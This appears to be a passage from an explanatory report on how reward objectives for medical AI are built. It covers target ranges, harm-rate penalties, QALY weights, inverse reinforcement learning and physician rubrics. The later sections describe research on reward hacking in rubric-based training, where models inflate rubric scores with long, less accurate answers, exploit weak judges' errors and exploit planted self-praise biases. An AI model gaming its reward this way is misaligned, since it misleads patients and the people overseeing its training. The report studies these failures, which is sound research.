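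Basu and colleagues, who work for the company Waymark, used records of 3,175 patients in Virginia and Washington and set aside a tenth for testing. They estimated that 46% of patients would have an acute event under the system's recommendations, compared with 58% under care teams' actual decisions, a difference of 12 percentage points (confidence interval 2 to 22). No care team followed the recommendations, so a second model predicted what would have happened if they had. The researchers call for a randomised trial.

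The recommendations also shifted a great deal.

| Recommendation | Care teams | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

Basu and colleagues explain that the system often detected substance use behind symptoms of anxiety or depression. That may be right, since the teams almost never offered support for substance use. They also report from their chart review that the system detected when poor housing worsened a patient's breathing. Yet it recommended housing assistance less than a third as often as the teams did, although 27% of the group had unstable housing. A warm home and enough to eat are worth having even if they prevent no hospital visits, but the reward gives little weight to that. Basu and colleagues acknowledge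 that their focus on acute care may miss quality of life and patient satisfaction. The mask only removes unsuitable actions, so it can't raise the value the system assigns to the ones that remain.

Masks also work only on actions. A designer can forbid a prescription but not a hypoglycaemic episode, which depends partly on chance and on the patient. The designer can limit only the rate or probability of such an outcome. An optimiser will then go right up to the limit if doing so increases its reward, because the objective gives no extra reward for staying well below it. A system may also meet the limit only for patients like those it trained on, as Kwon and colleagues found with their insulin algorithms.

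### Strict priority

Another option is to rank the factors by importance. Under *lexicographic* priority, the system compares treatments on the most important factor and uses the second only to break ties.

No weighted sum can reproduce strict priority between factors that vary continuously, however large the weight on the first factor. Suppose survival has a weight of a million and pain relief a weight of 1. A treatment that raises the chance of survival by one in ten million gains 0.1 points, so a single point of pain relief outweighs it, whereas strict priority would still favour the gain in survival. Vamplew and colleagues make the stronger point that no single number of any kind can represent a lexicographic ordering.

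Few patients would want this rule in its pure form, since it allows any amount of pain for the smallest gain in survival. Pihlakas describes a version with a threshold, in which the system puts safety first until it reaches a set level and then improves performance. If the threshold were a 95% chance of survival, the system would allow any amount of pain to raise a patient's chance from 94% to 95%, but after that it would prioritise comfort.

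To avoid such a sudden switch, Pihlakas suggests treating many safety objectives as soft constraints, with weights that grow exponentially as the patient moves further from the safe level. Small departures can then be traded against other objectives, but large ones almost never can. Any penalty can still be outweighed, though, so a designer who wants to rule out large departures entirely still needs a mask.

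### Target ranges

Factors that are best in a middle range need what Pihlakas calls *homeostatic* objectives, which penalise both too little and too much. The name comes from the way the body holds its temperature and fluids steady. With H as the reading and T as the target, a simple form is:

penalty = 0 if H is within 10 units of T; otherwise 10 × the distance between H and T

The Magni risk used in the insulin simulator is a smoother relative of this formula, deliberately lopsided where this one is symmetrical.

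A target range removes the reason to overshoot. It may also protect omitted factors to some extent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem requires a proxy that keeps rising with its factors, but this one stops improving once the reading is in range, so the system gains nothing from further treatment. Until then, it can sacrifice anything the objective leaves out. The objective also gives gentle and harsh treatments the same score if both keep the reading in range.

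Some goals apply to a total over time, such as keeping a week's dose of a painkiller between two limits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points to recent methods that can handle such goals by tracking a "stock" of what has accumulated so far.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could pursue such targets. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, were given a written description of a simulation and had to choose how much to consume at each of 100 steps. Consumption raised an internal level, which also changed at random. The models received one point for each unit consumed and the penalty above for leaving the range. Their input included the history so far and listed each reward separately, with no total. Each model attempted each task ten times.

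Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. With two independent targets, both sometimes drove one level far above its range. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level close to its target but added up to 325 units at a time to the second, which ended almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. By then, the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points per step, while consumption added a few hundred at most. In another run, the model performed well for about 40 steps before one level began to climb.

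In another task, the model divided ten units at each step between two quantities with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put all ten into the first quantity. It scored about 254 points over the run on the task's logarithmic scale, while dividing the same units to keep the quantities level would have scored about 337. It also incurred a growing penalty for imbalance. Adding a hint that balance is beneficial improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

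These failures are not evidence against using target ranges as objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the tasks so that the behaviour they wanted also earned the most reward, which means the models were failing to pursue a sound objective. The researchers suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier answers, or that training on weighted sums may have taught them to favour one objective, but did not test these explanations. They published examples but no overall failure rates, so it is not known how often the models fail this way. Newer models may not make the same mistakes. The models tested only read the rewards as text, and training a model on homeostatic rewards could give different results.

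### Limiting harm to individuals

All these objectives can still hide harm to individual patients if the system averages them over patients. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four imaginary patients who each receive surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery for everyone at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. Giving everyone surgery at the first step and medication at the second lowers the total to 29 and cuts the harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

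Li and colleagues define the *harm rate* of a treatment as the probability that a patient does worse with it than with a reference treatment, usually a less aggressive one. Their objective subtracts a penalty:

utility = outcome − β × harm rate

A higher β makes the system more cautious. At the second step in the example, surgery's average outcome is 3 per patient and its harm rate is 1/2, while medication's average is 2.75 and its harm rate is zero by definition. The system chooses medication if β is above 0.5. Li and colleagues also give a constrained version, which maximises the outcome while keeping the total harm rate under a set limit. They show that a suitable limit leads to the same policy as a given β. The limit applies to the average over patients, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular patient will avoid harm.

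The choice of reference treatment matters a great deal. At the second step, surgery gave the higher total even though it harmed two patients, so the others must have gained more from it than those two lost. If everyone receives medication, the patients who would have benefited from surgery miss out, and the harm rate ignores their loss. It also ignores the size of each harm, so a slightly slower recovery counts the same as a permanent disability. (Li and colleagues define a second measure, harm value, that does take size into account.)

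Measuring the harm rate is harder still, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments. Li and colleagues estimate it by assuming a correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 2 under either treatment. Their formula gives a harm rate of 36% if the outcomes are uncorrelated and 13% if the correlation is 0.9. The records would look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend repeating the analysis with a range of correlations.

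They tried the method on data describing 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. The table shows the results with a correlation of zero.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment recorded in the data | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Trained on the outcome alone | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Trained with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Trained with β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Trained with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

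With β at 5, the harm rate fell by 70% and the average outcome by 16%. Li and colleagues call the outcome comparable, but a 16% drop seems too large for that description. The comparison policies have identical harm rates at every correlation tested, although the formula makes harm depend on the correlation. The results therefore probably understate how uncertain the harm rates are.

### Whether one number can be enough

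A harm-rate penalty, a curve and a weighted sum each produce a single number, called a scalar reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising such a reward is enough to produce intelligence in all its forms. They acknowledged that agents have many goals, but said one number can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

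Vamplew and colleagues replied that a scalar reward, a single number, is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They used an example from Silver and colleagues' paper, a kitchen robot whose reward might be its user's healthy eating, positive feedback or endorphin levels. These goals can conflict, so a robot with a scalar reward must pursue one of them or some fixed mixture. A system that learns about each goal separately can adapt when priorities change. It can also show a doctor which trade-off it made, whereas a scalar system can show only that its action had the highest expected reward.

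The mathematical objection is strongest against weighted sums. A sum of logarithms is also a single number, and maximising it selects the moderate drug. Strict priority is an exception, but few patients want it in its pure form.

Whether a scalar reward is enough also depends on what it has to express. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is a particular policy, a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with it and −1 for any other is always enough. This is little help in medicine, because a designer who already knew the right treatment for every patient would not need to train a system to find it. If the reward has to express preferences among outcomes, those preferences must be rationally consistent and also satisfy an additivity condition. Without additivity, the system may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. *Settling the Reward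 Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions about what goals are, a scalar reward is enough if and only if the preferences obey five axioms.

Patients may not have preferences that a single number can represent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward rules out goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. A man with schizophrenia may be unable to say whether quieter voices are worth gaining 15 kg, and may not think that any amount of weight is equivalent to a given amount of quiet. A scalar reward has to rank the two outcomes anyway, so it uses the designer's ranking where the patient has none. A set of recommendations can leave the question open until he has tried a drug, though he will still have to take one of the drugs.

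## Where the weights come from, and whether wellbeing fits in one number

In most of the systems described so far, the designers chose the weights themselves. Health economists have long collected weights from the public instead, because health services have to compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is death.

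### From five questions to one number

The health score often comes from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Its five questions cover mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five answers to each question, which makes 3,125 combinations. Each country has its own *value set*, which gives every combination a single score. *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life* uses the German value set, whose scores run from 1 down to −0.661. Some scores are negative because the public considers those states worse than being dead.

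Researchers build a value set by interviewing members of the public, usually with a method called *time trade-off*. The interviewer describes a health state and offers a choice between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until the person has no preference. The score is:

score = years in full health ÷ years in the health state

Someone who finds six healthy years as good as ten years in severe pain gives severe pain a score of 0.6. Researchers ask people about a sample of health states and estimate scores for the rest with a statistical model.

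*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative called the standard gamble. The person chooses between living in the health state for certain and a gamble that brings either full health or death. The score is the chance of full health at which the two options seem equally good to them. The score depends partly on how the interviewer asks. A cautious person might accept no more than a 5% risk of death to escape a state, which gives a score of 0.95, yet be willing to give up two out of ten years of life to escape it, which gives a score of 0.8.

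The weights also depend on when people were asked. According to the *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research, researchers collected the UK public's preferences for the older, three-level EQ-5D questionnaire in 1993 and for the five-level one in 2023. *EQ-5D population norms for England* compares four ways of scoring answers from England's general population.

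### One side effect and two patients

Suppose two patients have the same disease and can choose between two drugs. Drug A gives ten more years of life but causes constant nausea. Drug B gives eight more years without nausea. Both patients would be in full health apart from the nausea, and both would report it on the EQ-5D as moderate discomfort. In a time trade-off, the first patient would give up half a year out of ten to avoid the nausea, and the second would give up three.

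| Whose valuation | Score for a year with nausea | QALYs from drug A | QALYs from drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.95 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Second patient | 0.70 | 7 | 8 |
| Average of the two | 0.825 | 8.25 | 8 |

The first patient should take drug A and the second drug B. A system that uses the average gives both of them drug A, so the second patient loses one QALY by her own valuation. Measuring the average more precisely would not help her, because the average is already correct and her valuation differs from it.

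The EQ-5D includes a scale from 0 to 100 on which patients rate their own health, and the two patients might well mark different points on it. But the value set uses only their answers to the five questions, which are identical. An average is reasonable for a health service deciding whether to pay for drug A at all, but Yu and colleagues point out that applying a group's valuations to an individual raises a question of autonomy.

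### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives?

Suppose two people will die without a drug that would give either of them ten more years, and there is only one dose. One is otherwise in full health. The other has a spinal injury, and her health scores 0.6 on the value set. The drug would give the first person 10 QALYs and the second 6, so a system that maximises QALYs gives the dose to the first. The second person loses her chance of treatment because she is already disabled. Disability campaigners argue that this treats her life as worth less.

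Defenders of the QALY reply that the score rates a state of health, not a person's worth. They add that health services mostly use QALYs to compare treatments for whole groups of patients. This is a fair defence of using QALYs to set a national drug budget, but it is weaker for an AI system that allocates livers or intensive-care beds, because such a system chooses between individuals.

Their stronger reply is that if every living person scored 1, a system that maximised total QALYs would have no reason to treat disability. Raising the injured woman's score from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years gains 3 QALYs, but the same treatment would gain nothing if she already scored 1.

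Some alternatives are designed to count the benefit of treating disability without penalising disabled people whose lives are at stake. The *equal value of life years gained*, which the US Institute for Clinical and Economic Review reports alongside QALYs, gives every added year the same value whatever the patient's health. Both people in the example would then gain equally from the drug. But if two drugs each add ten years and only one makes those years more comfortable, they get the same score. Another measure, *health years in total*, counts added years in full and adds improvements in health separately, so the two drugs would score differently. The objection has had legal force in the United States since 2010, when Congress barred Medicare from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

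### When patients rate their health higher than the public does

People with a disability often rate their health and their lives more highly than the public does when imagining the same condition. This is partly because healthy people asked to imagine blindness think about losing their sight, not about the many hours a blind person spends cooking, working or talking to friends. Another reason is *adaptation*, the way people adjust to a condition over time. They may learn new skills and find new pleasures, or simply come to expect less.

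This makes it hard to decide whose scores to use, because no single score gives a high value to both saving a blind person's life and restoring their sight. If the public scores blindness at 0.5 and blind people score it at 0.9, using the public's score means that each year of a blind person's life counts for 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.9. But using blind people's score reduces the benefit of restoring sight from 0.5 QALYs a year to 0.1.

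Patients adapt to poor health, which is a further problem for an AI system rewarded for their satisfaction. The system would gain little by treating a man who has got used to being housebound, and it could gain something by persuading other patients to expect less. Satisfaction is still evidence of wellbeing, because the new friends and skills that can come with adapting make a life better. A designer could also ask patients how much of their remaining life they would trade for better health. A man who rates his life at eight out of ten may still be willing to give up two of every ten years he has left to be able to walk.

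### What health scores leave out

The EQ-5D has no question about relationships, purpose or control over one's own life. Suppose an old woman moves from her house to a nursing home, where staff manage her pain better, so her score goes up. She has also lost her neighbours and her garden, and no longer decides when to get up. These losses are omitted factors, in the sense used earlier, because none of the five questions covers them directly.

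Broader questionnaires include ICECAP-A, which British researchers developed for adults. It covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. It would pick up some of what the woman lost, though it has no question about pain.

Life-satisfaction surveys ask people a single question about how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The woman does her own weighting, so nobody has to decide in advance how much a garden matters. But her answer also reflects her son's divorce and the weather, which makes it a poor training signal. Suppose better insulin dosing raises satisfaction by 0.1 points, and answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and a system that had to learn from individual doses would need far more.

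In 2020 the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect wellbeing. Developers consult users and other people affected, choose indicators from areas such as health, work, community and satisfaction with life, and collect data on them. They then use the results to improve the system and repeat the process. In the nursing-home case, a single satisfaction score could fall without showing why, while this process could reveal that the woman had become lonely, provided somebody had chosen an indicator for loneliness.

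But IEEE 7010 does not provide weights for combining the indicators. If a system reduces pain but increases loneliness, the developers still have to decide whether that is an improvement. Even a noisy life-satisfaction score can be used directly as a reward, while a set of indicators is better suited to checking a system trained on something else.

### Asking patients

Emerson and colleagues designed their adjustable insulin controller, PAINT, so that patients could supply the weights without stating numbers. A patient looks at a graph of her past blood glucose and insulin doses and draws a line beneath it, higher where the controller did what she wants and lower where it did not. A neural network learns to predict the height of the line and then labels the rest of her records, and its predictions become the reward.

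To stop a mistaken drawing from producing dangerous doses, the researchers first trained a cautious policy on the Magni risk score. The final policy maximises, on average:

λ × value of the dose under her preferences − (dose − cautious dose)²

The patient sets λ with a slider. The higher she sets it, the more the controller follows her preferences rather than staying close to the cautious policy.

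In the 2025 study, Emerson and colleagues generated the labels with preset formulas instead of patients' drawings, and tested the method on three virtual patients. They report 15% less glycaemic risk than a standard controller adjusted for the same goals, but the benefit depended on the goal. Risk fell by 30% when the aim was more time in the healthy range and by 15% when it was steadier glucose, but did not fall when the aim was fewer lows.

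The controller responded strongly to some requests. When asked for an average glucose of 200 mg/dL in the simulated patient, it reached that level, but her risk was about 65% higher than with no target. It responded less well when the researchers rewarded larger doses in the two hours before meals, giving more insulin after meals instead. Time in the healthy range after meals still rose from 33% to 44%. Emerson and colleagues suggest that doses before meals varied too little in the training records for the system to learn from them.

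They also reversed some of the labels to imitate patients' mistakes, and performance held up even with 80% of them reversed. The researchers count this in favour of safety, but it also suggests that the labels contributed little for these goals, since the cautious policy already pursued healthy and steady glucose. If a patient had a more unusual goal, her real preferences might be as easy to override as the false ones. The reward network receives only glucose, insulin and carbohydrate figures, so a patient who is tired of alarms at night has no direct way to express that.

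### Inferring weights from doctors' decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to find a reward that would explain recorded decisions. Suppose doctors can raise a patient's blood pressure by 5 points by giving an extra litre of fluid, and they do so about half the time. If they are weighing only those two things, they must see the harm of a litre of fluid as about equal to the benefit of 5 points of blood pressure. With thousands of such decisions, a computer can estimate weights for many factors at once.

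Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied the method to the records of 14,012 intensive-care patients. Every hour, their system chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward was a weighted sum of changes in measures of the patient's condition, with weights that it adjusted during training. Some of these measures came from guidelines for diagnosing sepsis, such as blood pressure, lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen) and a score for organ failure. Yu and Huang added blood oxygen level and clotting time, which a separate analysis had linked most closely to death.

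Yu and Huang estimated that 11.3% of patients would die under the policy trained with blood pressure, lactate and the two added factors in the reward, compared with 14.5% under the doctors. With only blood pressure and lactate, the estimate was 17.2%, higher than under the doctors. With all the factors, it was 12.2%, so including more of them did not always help. Yu and Huang estimated each policy's reward from the records and converted it into a death rate, using the relationship between reward and deaths in past patients, rather than testing the policies in a trial.

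Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume that the recorded decisions were good, or at least that doctors were pursuing the right goals. If doctors give too much fluid out of habit, the method infers that they see little harm in it, and a system trained on the result will also give that harm little weight. If they choose a cheaper drug because an insurer will not pay for a better one, the method may infer that they prefer the cheaper drug.

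Yu and Huang's system recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors had given. The doctors may have had the right goals but pursued them badly, in which case their weights are worth copying but their doses are not. Or their goals may have been wrong too. Their decisions alone can't show which, because many combinations of goals and mistakes would produce the same records. Adding factors linked to death brings in evidence from outside the doctors' choices, but treating a factor that predicts death doesn't necessarily prevent death, as CAST showed. Even perfect inference would recover only what the doctors valued, which may differ from what their patients valued.

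### Taking weights from a language model

A language model that recommends treatment has an implicit weighting of benefits and harms, whether or not anyone chose it. Yu and colleagues trace part of this weighting to the people whose judgements developers use in training. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, those people were about 40 contractors.

Yu and colleagues' main example is a 14-year-old boy who is short but not unusually so. His growth-hormone level is below the usual US cut-off but above the one in many other countries. Daily injections for two years might add a couple of centimetres, or nothing. They gave the case to GPT-4 three times, telling it to act once as the boy's doctor, once as his insurer and once as his parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that the model recommended treatment as the doctor and gave a scientific-sounding case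 for refusal as the insurer. The demonstration used only one patient and one model, but it shows that whoever writes the instructions can change the weights without changing any medical fact.

Later studies measured the weights that models use when they are simply told to act as a doctor. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 dilemmas, with the help of a language model, in which both options are medically reasonable. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient against their will and letting them go. Each case has labels for how the two options affect four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Physicians reviewed the cases and revised the labels in 36% of them. The researchers then estimated each decision-maker's weights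 from its choices:

log odds of choosing the first option = sum over the four values of (weight × difference between the options)

The 25 US physicians on the panel often disagreed, with neither option getting more than 70% of their votes in 24 of the 50 cases. When the researchers put each case to each of the 12 models ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent where physicians were divided. Repeating a question to the same model therefore probably won't give a patient the different view that a second doctor might.

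Eight models had priorities within the range of individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. These percentages exaggerate the gap in behaviour. The formula that produces them turns a difference of 0.5 between two weights into an almost sevenfold difference in their shares, although it changes the odds of a choice by a factor of only about 1.6 for each step of difference between the options. When eight physicians relabelled the cases from scratch, the order of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, though most of the outliers remained the furthest from the panel. (OpenAI paid for part of the research.)

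Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the cases. Rewording them changed fewer than 9% of the answers from three models, and reversing the values at stake changed 23%. When the cases stayed the same, 3% of the answers changed. So the models responded to more than the wording, but they usually gave the same recommendation even after the reversal.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models change their recommendations when patients say what they want. Four models read two cases, one of cancer and one of chest discomfort, with patient statements such as a preference for quality over length of life. They scored their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their scores moved by only 13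 to 27% of the possible range on average. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the shift. Making it score each option against those values increased the shift, though with so few cases the increase could be due to chance.

A small shift can be appropriate, since some chest pain needs the same tests whatever the patient prefers. Basu also had no doctors' answers for comparison. But a model's statement that it has considered a patient's values is poor evidence that those values affected its advice.

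The choice of model matters less in some tests. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues put 60 short dilemmas to five models in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026). Four of the models approved the proposed action in 39 to 44% of answers, while the small Llama-3-8B approved it in 17%. Pairs of models disagreed about a fifth of the time, so models with similar approval rates can make different decisions about the same patient.

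### When patient, clinician and payer disagree

Averaging everyone's weights or taking a vote may not settle a disagreement fairly. Yu and colleagues warn that competing parties' valuations are fundamentally incompatible, and cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. To illustrate the problem with the boy's case, suppose he prefers treatment now, then waiting for another test, then refusal. His doctor prefers waiting, then refusal, then treatment now. His insurer prefers refusal, then treatment now, and likes waiting least because it would have to pay for more tests and perhaps for the treatment as well.

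Two of the three prefer treatment now to waiting, two prefer waiting to refusal, and two prefer refusal to treatment now, so whatever the system recommends, a majority would prefer another option.

Dividing authority among the patient, clinician and payer makes more sense than blending their weights. The patient has the best claim to decide how much avoiding nausea or living longer matters to her. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) notes that autonomy often takes precedence when the principles of medical ethics conflict. The clinician can rule out unsafe or useless treatments, however much the patient wants them. The payer can decide what it will fund, and an average value set is appropriate for that decision because the money comes from everyone. A patient's own weights can't settle who gets a scarce liver, since other patients have an equal claim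 to be heard.

This division works only if each party applies its weights just to its own decisions. An insurer may refuse to pay for growth hormone, but if it also writes the instructions for the system that advises the family, the family may mistake a decision about money for a medical opinion. Developers have interests too, and *Directional AI Advice* (2026) argues that they have built caution into their models partly to limit their own liability, and that this affects patients' care at scale. In its experiment, patients with access to a language model also reported following their doctors' recommendations less.

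Basu describes a proposal for labels, like those on food, that would disclose a medical model's values. The boy's parents could learn from such a label that the system leans towards refusing treatment. To overrule the system, they would also need a right of appeal, which the draft review of the UK's liver scheme recommended for patients who dispute their priority.

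## Physicians' checklists as rewards for medical language models

A label can disclose a finished model's values, but developers can also try to build in good values during training. One way is to have physicians list what a good answer to each question should contain. This list, with a weight on each criterion, is called a *rubric*. A second language model, the *judge model*, checks an answer against the rubric, and the result becomes the reward.

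In several experiments published in 2026, models learned to score higher on rubrics while giving worse medical answers. This happened even though a rubric may have thirty criteria, compared with one for the insulin reward, and so ought to leave out much less.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria, written by a group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Criteria have positive weights if they describe what an answer should do and negative weights if they describe mistakes, so an answer "meets" a negative criterion by making the mistake.

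score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which physicians agreed on and which apply to many conversations. In one conversation, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply, each worth five points. The model meets the first if it conveys enough urgency without alarm and gives a referral that isn't buried in text. It meets the second if it seeks the details needed to tell whether the fever is an emergency, or says what to do in each likely case.

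Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets such a criterion. OpenAI collected 60,896 of their verdicts and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the average physician's score as 0.65, ranging from 0.57 on how detailed an answer should be to 0.74 on tasks with health data. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual judge, scored 0.71. It did at least as well as the average physician in five of the seven themes, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026). A judge model can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, although it still disagrees with them often.

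In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats with clinicians. Evaluations of leading models on these benchmarks now penalise long answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

### One training step

Suppose a woman writes that she has had crushing chest pain for an hour. The model being trained writes several answers to her message, often eight or sixteen. The judge model reads each one and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. The table shows an invented rubric and two of the answers. (Real rubrics often have 20 to 30 criteria.)

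| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Tells her not to drive | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the possible causes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Describes the tests a doctor might order | 5 | No | Yes |
| Advises on diet and smoking | 4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 16/30 = 0.53 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

The training program then compares each reward with the average for the group. If the average is 0.6, the program adjusts the model to make answers like the second slightly more likely and answers like the first slightly less likely. It repeats this with many questions, for hundreds of steps.

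Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers mostly train on RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models, and keep the physicians' criteria for testing.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The reward is only as accurate as the judge's verdicts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared a cheap, weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with seven billion parameters, on RubricHub's medical and science questions. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the verdicts but played no part in the training.

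Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Because only unanimous rejections counted, the true error rates may be higher. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge.

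The weak judge would have looked tolerable in a check before this training. On the medical answers the model gave then, the judge agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts and gave undeserved credit in 10%. But most of the criteria were unmet at that stage, so the undeserved credits were a much larger share of all the credits it gave. Training then favoured the kinds of answer the judge wrongly credited.

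The answers also got worse with the weak judge. On HealthBench, the model trained with that judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36%). The criterion asks for two or more things and the answer supplies only some of them. For example, it gives a dose of paracetamol but omits the daily maximum.
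- *Treating something implied as if the answer had said it* (35%). The criterion requires a statement that chest pain can mean a heart attack. The answer recommends a cardiologist, and the judge fills in the reason.
- *Matching too loosely* (29%). The criterion requires a warning about ibuprofen and kidney disease, and the judge accepts a general remark about painkillers.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge would probably make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

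The weak judge's scores rose until the end of training, so they could not be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not require the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

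A judge model may also favour features that have nothing to do with medicine. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases on purpose:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1. It also learned to exploit bonuses for particular words and for phrases of blessing, scoring 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, but never learned to exploit one for a particular format. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread fastest.

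A bonus worth half the normal scale is a very strong bias. These runs show the damage a bias can do, but they don't measure how biased ordinary judges are.

### Better verdicts and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether accurate verdicts were enough. They showed the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

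The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1, conciseness by 2.9 and overall quality by 1.0.

The researchers think the cause is what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of 500, 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 9% was on criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something harmful is absent. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

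Listing what an answer should mention is easy, but listing every way it could mislead is very hard. Physicians also have this difficulty, though to a lesser degree, since 76% of the weight in HealthBench is on things to include. Correctness and brevity are omitted factors in the sense used throughout this report. But Mahmoud and colleagues observed only that the changes happened together, and say their analysis doesn't prove the cause.

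### Why a sum can hide a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes most of the problem to summing the scores for individual criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with the usual weighted sum. They then measured *coverage*, the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation, and *appropriateness*, the score on the consensus criteria, which the model had not trained on.

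Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, so a physician-written rubric doesn't guarantee that a higher score means a better answer. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two criteria.

The chest-pain table shows how this can happen. The second answer loses ten points for not mentioning an ambulance, but gains fourteen for causes, tests and lifestyle advice. A small model may not reliably have the clinical reasoning needed to recognise an emergency, but it can write about diet and smoking in reply to almost anyone. A system that maximises the total score will therefore gain these easier points first.

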